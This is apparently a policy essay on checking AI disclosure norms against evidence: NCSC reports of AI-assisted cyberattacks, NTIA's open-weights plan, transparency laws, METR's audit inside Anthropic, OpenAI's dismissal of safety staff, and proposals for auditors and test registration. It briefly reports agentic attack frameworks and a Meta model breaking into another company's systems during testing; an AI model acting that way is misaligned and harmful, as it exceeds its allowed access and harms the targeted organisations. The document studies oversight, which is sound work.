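A finding of no harm so far can change within weeks, as it did in Britain in autumn 2026. When the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) launched its annual report on 3 November, it warned of an unprecedented rise in cyberattacks in the coming months. AI was helping companies find and fix very large numbers of flaws, but experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in attackers exploiting them, according to Martin (2026) in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. Three weeks later, the agency said it had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*.

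The two statements may not conflict, because exploitation of newly found flaws is a narrower measure than attacks that use AI. But anyone who had relied on the country's best-informed agency to settle the question on 3 November would have missed a rise that had begun two months earlier.

The NCSC attributed the lower cost of attacks to attackers combining "agentic offensive frameworks", software that lets an AI model carry out an attack step by step, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to hosted ones. Programmers had built the frameworks for companies that wanted to test their own defences. The most prominent framework, Artex, was reportedly behind a break-in at the European Commission in October. None of the weaknesses the attackers used were new, and the agency thought ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks it had seen.

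This is credible evidence that open models contribute to real attacks, because it comes from an agency that handles the incidents and does not sell models. It does not establish how much they contribute. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August and the rise began in September, but the timing does not show that the model caused the rise, since the frameworks were also spreading and Martin does not name a model. The attacks are also noisy and easy to spot, so part of the measured rise could reflect how visible they are.

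Restricting open weights prevents fewer attacks if attackers can switch to resold access to closed models. Suppose 60% of these attacks use open models, and two thirds of the people responsible would switch to resold access if they had no open model. Keeping the models closed would then prevent 20% of the attacks rather than 60%. The NCSC could narrow the uncertainty by publishing how many of the incidents it investigates involved an open model, how many involved resold access, and in how many it could not tell. Closed developers would also learn how much resold access to their own models contributes.

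### Did the NeurIPS statements change anything?

Norms that call for disclosure need the same checks. In 2021 NeurIPS replaced its year-old requirement for broader-impact statements with a checklist. The statements written under that requirement gave researchers a large body of text to study.

Carolyn Ashurst and colleagues collected the statements from all the papers accepted in 2020 and analysed how fully authors engaged and whether they discussed harms as well as benefits. They concluded that such a rule needs better incentives, clearer guidance and more open discussion. Priyanka Nanayakkara, Jessica Hullman and Nicholas Diakopoulos read a sample of 300 and found that authors differed widely in how specific they were and how much uncertainty they expressed. David Liu and colleagues later examined 231 statements from 2021, along with the public ethics reviews, and looked at whom the authors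 held responsible for preventing harm.

These studies are good evidence of what researchers write when a conference asks for a statement. The text of a statement can't show whether the rule led anyone to choose a different project, withhold some code or add a safeguard. An author who had always worried about misuse and one who had never considered it before could write the same paragraph.

ICML, which had no such requirement in 2020, is an obvious comparison. Suppose the share of papers whose authors limited their release rose from 2% to 4% at NeurIPS between 2019 and 2020, and from 2% to 3% at ICML. The estimated effect would be one percentage point. Even if a researcher coded every accepted paper at both conferences, roughly 5,200 in all, the margin of error would be about 1.8 points, too large to distinguish that effect from zero. Many authors also publish at both conferences and might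 carry the habit of limiting release from one to the other.

NeurIPS could have learned more by asking a random half of authors for a statement and later comparing what the two halves released. A conference that introduces a rule for everyone at once loses its easiest chance to find out whether the rule works. The NeurIPS organisers had already run a randomised experiment in 2014, when they sent some papers to two separate committees to test how consistent their reviewing was.

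### NTIA's plan to collect evidence and act on it

The most complete official plan for checking a disclosure norm against events appears in a July 2024 report on open weights by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). President Biden had requested the report. NTIA concluded that the evidence was insufficient either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It also argued that a ban at that point would have prevented the government from gathering the evidence it needed.

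NTIA proposed that the government collect evidence about what models could do and how people used them, compare it with separate thresholds for each risk, and act when the evidence crossed a threshold. For each risk, NTIA also wanted leading indicators, meaning signs of what open models would soon be able to do. The main indicator was what closed models could do.

NTIA's *Appendix* illustrates the method with a model that helps people make a weapon. It uses a grid with two indicators: how much training a person would still need, from a doctorate down to none, and how hard the materials are to get, from heavily regulated suppliers down to a local shop. Each combination has a set of possible responses. If the model helped only people with a master's degree or higher, and the materials were heavily regulated, the government would do nothing. If someone with a master's degree could make the weapon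 with materials from a specialist supplier that faced no legal restrictions, the government would consider restricting either the models or the materials. NTIA stressed that the grid was only an example, and that the responsible agency could decline to follow it.

The grid is very useful because it specifies in advance how to respond to a given observation, which OpenAI had not done with GPT-2. It also treats controlling materials as an alternative to secrecy. But its indicators measure ability, so a government using it would still need outcome data to learn whether people with that ability were causing harm.

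NTIA used the phrase "policymaking runway" for the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open model matching it. Restrictions work best within that period. If the runway is four months, testing takes two and a legal restriction takes another six, the restriction arrives four months too late. With lags as short as those of 2026, the plan could work only if officials had agreed on the thresholds and prepared the legal measures before the closed model appeared. NTIA admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of these risks.

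President Trump revoked Biden's order on AI in January 2025, on his first day back in office. His AI Action Plan, published that July, gave NTIA the different job of bringing people together to encourage small and medium-sized businesses to adopt open models, according to the Open Source Initiative's *White House releases AI Action Plan, includes Open Source*. Parts of the 2024 plan survive elsewhere in the government.

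| NTIA's step | Public record by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Collect evidence | CAISI has evaluated several Chinese open-weight models, including how far they trail American ones |
| Compare it with thresholds | No published thresholds for open weights |
| Act | A voluntary review of new models that reportedly exempts American open weights |

The first step has gone furthest. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) describes CAISI as running an evaluation programme, but finds that the public record does not show how agencies use the findings in any decision. The other lever in NTIA's grid is materials. The Wilson Center found no new government-wide system for enforcing checks on synthetic DNA orders, although a 2024 framework still applies to federally funded research.

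Nobody outside the government can tell whether officials compared any evidence with a threshold before exempting American open-weight models from the US frontier model review, because the White House has not published the review's framework. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, reported in August that the White House had no plans to publish it. In mid-October it was still secret, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, could not establish which models it covered. The exemption might be sensible. Officials may have judged that the benefits outweigh the risks, or that a review would achieve little while Chinese developers release similar models.

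The government had also not acted against the Chinese developers through its main trade blacklist by October (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). On 2 December, the Business Software Alliance, a software trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, citing lower costs across many industries (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). A week earlier, the NCSC had named such models as one reason that attacks had become cheaper. Under NTIA's plan, lawmakers could have weighed these two claims against a threshold written down before either organization made its case.

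## Keeping the evidence open to outside checking

Most of the checks in the last section need records that somebody else holds. Email companies have the old spam, the NCSC has the incident files, and a developer knows more than anyone about how people misuse its hosted models. A critic who wants to judge whether a developer was right to withhold a model needs test results that the developer can also withhold. Casper and colleagues argued that this leaves the public evidence lopsided.

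### How the record gets distorted

In theory, silence should count against a company. If everyone knows that a developer ran a test, and that it would have published a good result, then an unpublished result must be bad. But outsiders rarely know which tests a developer ran. Let b be the chance that a model has a certain fault and t the chance that the developer tested for it. If the test is always right and the developer publishes only good results, the chance of a fault after the developer has said nothing is

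b / (b + (1 − b)(1 − t))

Suppose readers think there is a 20% chance that a model has a fault, and that its company would publish the result of an accurate test only if it found no fault. If the company publishes nothing, readers should raise their estimate to 33% if they think there is a 50% chance the test was run, to 71% if they think there is a 90% chance, and to 100% if they are certain it was run. Hiding a bad result therefore raises much less suspicion when a company keeps its list of tests private.

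Developers can also leave testers too little time to find faults. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that some people testing OpenAI's o3 model had less than a week, while testers of GPT-4 had had six months. One GPT-4 tester said some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. If a fault takes two months to find on average, and is equally likely to turn up on any day, testers have an 11% chance of finding it in a week and a 95% chance in six months.

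Reuters found Anthropic and OpenAI seeking contracts that can stop evaluators from publishing what they find. OpenAI also used to ask departing employees to promise not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice in May 2024, after journalists reported it.

Readers can see where a report has been redacted, but a company can also leave evidence out without mentioning it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined part of a risk report that Anthropic published in February 2026. That section's argument relied substantially on nonpublic evidence, and METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

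### Scoring companies on what they disclose

The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index by Wan and colleagues measures part of the problem by scoring companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. Companies could report on themselves, and the researchers collected public information on those that did not.

IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Meta fell from 60 in 2024 to 31, though the new criteria may explain part of the drop. Companies were least open about training data, computing power and what happened after release, the areas where someone checking a disclosure norm most needs information.

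The index records whether a company discloses something, but nobody at the index can check whether the disclosure is true. A company earns the point for describing its risk tests even if the tests are poor. The score also doesn't show whether anyone used the information. To find out, a researcher could count how often regulators, buyers and scientists rely on each disclosure, or ask them to make a decision with and without it.

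### What the law makes public

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarises their risk assessments and states the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, though the law doesn't require them to use outside evaluators.

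A company may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. Companies must also send a state office reports of serious incidents and summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The public does not see these submissions, but the office must publish an anonymised summary of the incidents each year, starting in 2027.

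After amendments, New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar to California's law. But it gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, while California usually allows 15 days.

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply with the Act's other duties, and developers who reject it must show compliance another way. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety. Under the code, companies send full safety reports to the EU's AI Office and publish a summary only when that is needed to assess or reduce serious risks.

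| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What the public gets | What companies can keep from the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Safety framework; report on each new frontier model | Redacted secrets; individual incident reports; risks of internal use |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Safety framework, on terms close to California's | Much the same as in California |
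| EU AI Act and code of practice | In force; fines possible since August 2026 | Summary of training data; sometimes a summary of safety reports | Full technical documents and safety reports |
| White House accord | Signed in September 2026; voluntary | Nothing it requires | Auditors' findings |
| US pre-release review | Voluntary; terms unpublished | Nothing it is known to require | Apparently everything |

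All three laws let governments see more than the public does. This is reasonable for dangerous details, but it means the public has to trust the official who reads the report instead of the company. The penalties differ greatly. California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation, and the EU can fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover. A million dollars is very little to Anthropic. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the company's leaked prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion.

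None of the laws has been in force long enough for anyone to measure whether it made published safety claims more accurate. New York is not a useful comparison, because the large companies must already comply with California's law and will probably publish the same documents in both states.

### Two voluntary arrangements

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Companies monitor their models, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor checks that the controls work, and an independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure problems get fixed.

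The outside auditor is the most useful part, but the findings go to the company's own board, and none of the layers requires the company to publish them. The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters that it was only "a start". The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump was also considering a ten-person board to police AI safety but did not say who would sit on it.

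Two weeks after the signing, Anthropic announced that METR staff were working inside the company. The accord may not have caused this, since Anthropic had separately promised stronger outside assessment in September. A better test of the accord's effect would be whether signatories that had made no such promise now appoint auditors.

The government's voluntary review of new models before release is even harder to assess, because the White House has not published its terms. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, calls the review "voluntary in name only" because a company that refuses could face export controls or other intervention. He argues that the reported exemption for open-weight models makes no sense. In August, Meta disclosed that its closed model Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into another company's systems during testing. Meta was planning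 to release the weights of the next version, which would need no review under the reported exemption.

Supporters of the exemption reply that reviewing an open model's safeguards is pointless when users can remove them in minutes. MacCarthy answers that people can remove safeguards from closed models too. This is only partly convincing because the owner of a hosted model can still cut off a user's access. A better answer is that a review can test what the model can do without safeguards, as AISI did with its simulated network. Anyone can run such tests on an open model after release, so outsiders will eventually get the evidence, but by then nobody can withdraw the weights.

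### METR inside Anthropic

METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic shows that an outsider can learn a lot, though little of it may reach the public. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the process. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free.

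METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

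The public version omits the best evidence. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on what was removed. METR used that right and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The omission is more serious because much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and another analyst might have read it differently.

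One difference between the public and private evidence is known. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same report, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

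Anthropic's public sentence was consistent with its best estimate but left out the doubt about it. Readers most needed to know about that doubt because the company was judging how close its models were to a warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

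For readers who can't see the evidence behind a company's safety case, a reviewer's endorsement is informative only if the reviewer endorses sound cases more often than unsound ones. If a case has an even chance of being sound, and the reviewer endorses 90% of sound cases and 30% of unsound ones, an endorsement raises the chance that the case is sound to 75%. If the reviewer endorses 90% of both, the chance stays at 50%. METR does not always agree with the conclusions it reviews. In its first review of the February report, METR (2026) found that the text did not adequately support the report's conclusion. It then issued a second review to cover changes that Anthropic was making.

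Heavy redaction is also unusual for METR. METR (2025) judged the redactions in an earlier Anthropic report justified on balance. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that nothing redacted was important to its conclusions, apart from the cases it notes. The November assessment concerned how Anthropic does its research. Rivals would value that information more than most safety evidence, so the heavy redaction may not be the start of a trend. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of having the assessment at all.

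### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators depend on employees who will talk to them. On 1 October 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had also asked METR to audit the incident, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. METR published a detailed report in late August.

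OpenAI says the three researchers mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures and broke the trust their work required. The company told Forlini (2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*) that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations. It did not connect the dismissals with METR or Hugging Face. Chan (2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*) reports that the company later said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

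Korbak says OpenAI told him orally, but not in writing, that it dismissed him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang says OpenAI told her it dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She says the company had given her that access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. Balesni believes the company dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In a joint letter on 8 October, the three denied leaking concerns about a new model to the news site The Information, and wrote that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. They feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or limiting what auditors could see.

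The two accounts are partly compatible. An employee assigned to talk to an auditor can still send the auditor something the rules forbid, and a company can enforce a genuine rule more strictly against people who cause it trouble. Outsiders cannot tell which happened. It would help to know what the rules allowed Korbak to share, what he sent, whether METR thought any of it improper, and how OpenAI had treated similar breaches by other staff. OpenAI may have legal reasons not to discuss former employees in public, but with the three people's consent it could show the file to an independent investigator and let the investigator publish a conclusion.

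Whoever is right, other employees will tell auditors less if they believe that talking to one could end their careers. The letter describes colleagues as "afraid to speak", but its signatories are parties to the dispute. METR could provide better evidence by reporting whether OpenAI's staff answered its questions less fully after October than before.

SB 53 protects employees who assess catastrophic risks if they report a serious danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with power to investigate. A private evaluator such as METR is not on that list, so an employee who told only METR about a danger might lack the law's protection. Nobody has said publicly that Korbak's messages concerned such a danger.

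### When companies have good reason for secrecy

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not publishing everything relevant to safety. Some of that information could help malicious people, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive.

The first reason is strongest for the working details of a dangerous test. The questions and correct answers in a biological weapons test could help an attacker for many years. The reason is much weaker for the score, the number of attempts and the date. Keeping test questions private also helps keep them out of later models' training data.

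Commercial secrecy is easier to abuse, but it can benefit the public as well as the company. If faster rivals leave everyone less time for safety work, a method that speeds up AI research is worth hiding for a while. Anthropic gave this reason for the November redactions. It no longer applies once competitors have the method. OpenAI faced a similar choice over its perplexity figures and published them, so the companies disagree about how much such information helps a competitor.

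A good test of whether a company is justified in keeping a fact secret is whether a rival or an attacker could use it to do something new. Secrecy about Anthropic's training methods would probably be justified under this test. Secrecy about the admission that its research might be going more than twice as fast would not, because Anthropic had already announced that the speed-up was significant, and the added uncertainty about its size gives rivals nothing to copy. A company might also want secrecy to avoid embarrassment or lawsuits, but outsiders have no reason to accept it on those grounds.

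### Protecting people who test in good faith

A researcher who tries to make a hosted model misbehave usually breaks its terms of service, and may lose their account or face a lawsuit. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Shayne Longpre and colleagues (2024) asked companies to promise not to sue people who test in good faith and follow the rules for reporting flaws, and not to suspend their accounts. Bommasani and colleagues recommended this kind of safe harbour to California as part of an approach they call "trust but verify", but SB 53 does not include one.

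Since 2022, American prosecutors have been told not to charge people under the main federal hacking law for good-faith security research. The policy does not bind companies, and it is unclear how far it covers research on bias or dangerous advice. The European code goes further because companies that sign it promise not to retaliate against independent evaluators who follow certain conditions, such as leaving users' confidential data alone. These companies also generally cannot delay publication for more than 30 business days.

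These protections help people find faults in models they can already use, but they don't help someone who needs internal records or an unreleased model. Some people may also claim the protections by calling themselves researchers after the company catches them. The conditions should therefore depend on what a person did and reported, which a company can check more easily than motives.

### Auditors with a right to publish

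Auditors can see a company's internal records, but the company often chooses the auditors. The best evidence on why this matters comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to pick and pay the firms that measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Esther Duflo and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment with 473 plants. For a random half, the researchers assigned auditors at random, a central fund paid them a fixed fee, and other engineers rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants they audited later polluted less.

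The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most. Rechecking is also easier for a chimney's emissions, which a second engineer can measure, than for a model's risk, about which two honest experts may disagree. The experiment is still stronger causal evidence than anyone has for AI audits, and it suggests that how auditors are chosen and paid, and whether their work is rechecked, deserve as much attention as what they can access.

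METR meets part of this standard. It says it is funded by donations, and it publishes its policy on conflicts of interest. But Anthropic chose to give it access, provides it with free computing, and could decline to invite it back. Nobody with the same access rechecks METR's work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Solaiman, now head of policy at Hugging Face, wanted repeatable tests and expert evaluators as well as access. A second evaluator, assigned by someone other than Anthropic, could repeat a sample of METR's analysis on the unredacted data.

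Evaluators can reduce the risk that extra auditors leak information, which companies may raise as an objection. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and uses codenames for the most sensitive models, even among its own staff. It is harder to settle what an auditor may publish. Companies would end the access if auditors had a right to publish every detail, but the audit would be worthless if a company could veto its conclusions. The November terms are a workable minimum, since METR could state its main conclusions and flag what Anthropic had removed. They would be better if someone other than Anthropic decided whether each redaction was justified. METR (2026) has already made this kind of assessment for another Anthropic report, reading the full text and judging the redactions against four criteria.

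### Registering tests in advance

If a developer must list its safety tests before running them, outsiders know which results to expect. In the formula above, t becomes 100% for every registered test, and a missing result is as damaging as a bad one. The entry for each test should include the model, the method, the number of attempts and the score that would change the developer's decision. If the method is dangerous, the developer can publish a cryptographic hash of the plan and give the plan itself to an auditor.

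Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) looked at large heart-disease trials funded by the US government. Of the 30 published before 2000, when registration became standard for such trials, 17 found a significant benefit, compared with two of the 25 published later. Other things changed over those decades, including the treatments being compared, so registration may explain only part of the fall. But the drop from 57% to 8% still strongly suggests that researchers' freedom to choose the outcome afterwards had made treatments look better than they were.

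A company could respond by registering fewer tests. METR has acknowledged that disclosure duties may discourage developers from looking for risks, according to a summary on PulseAugur. Regulators would therefore have to require a minimum set of tests. Developers also need to be free to run unplanned tests, which they can label as exploratory, because many dangerous abilities come as a surprise.

### Sealed records

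Some evidence is too sensitive to publish now but could be published later. A company could deposit the full version of a redacted report with an independent body, publish its hash so that readers can detect any later changes, and set a date for its release. Patent offices similarly publish most applications 18 months after filing.

That period would also suit much of what Anthropic removed from METR's assessment. If open-weight developers catch up in three to ten months, most of the competitive value should be gone within 18 months, and the evidence from November 2026 could be opened in May 2028. Anthropic might still be ahead in some respects by then, so the independent body could extend the seal, provided it published its reasons. Instructions for making a weapon should stay sealed permanently.

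SB 53 provides the first half of this scheme by requiring developers to keep the full documents for five years. A court or prosecutor may be able to demand them, but nobody has to publish them once the reason for secrecy has gone. A few people could also read them earlier. Mowshowitz supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and suggests that legislators read METR's full assessment. Legislators would then learn in 2026, while there was still time to act, what the public might learn in 2028.
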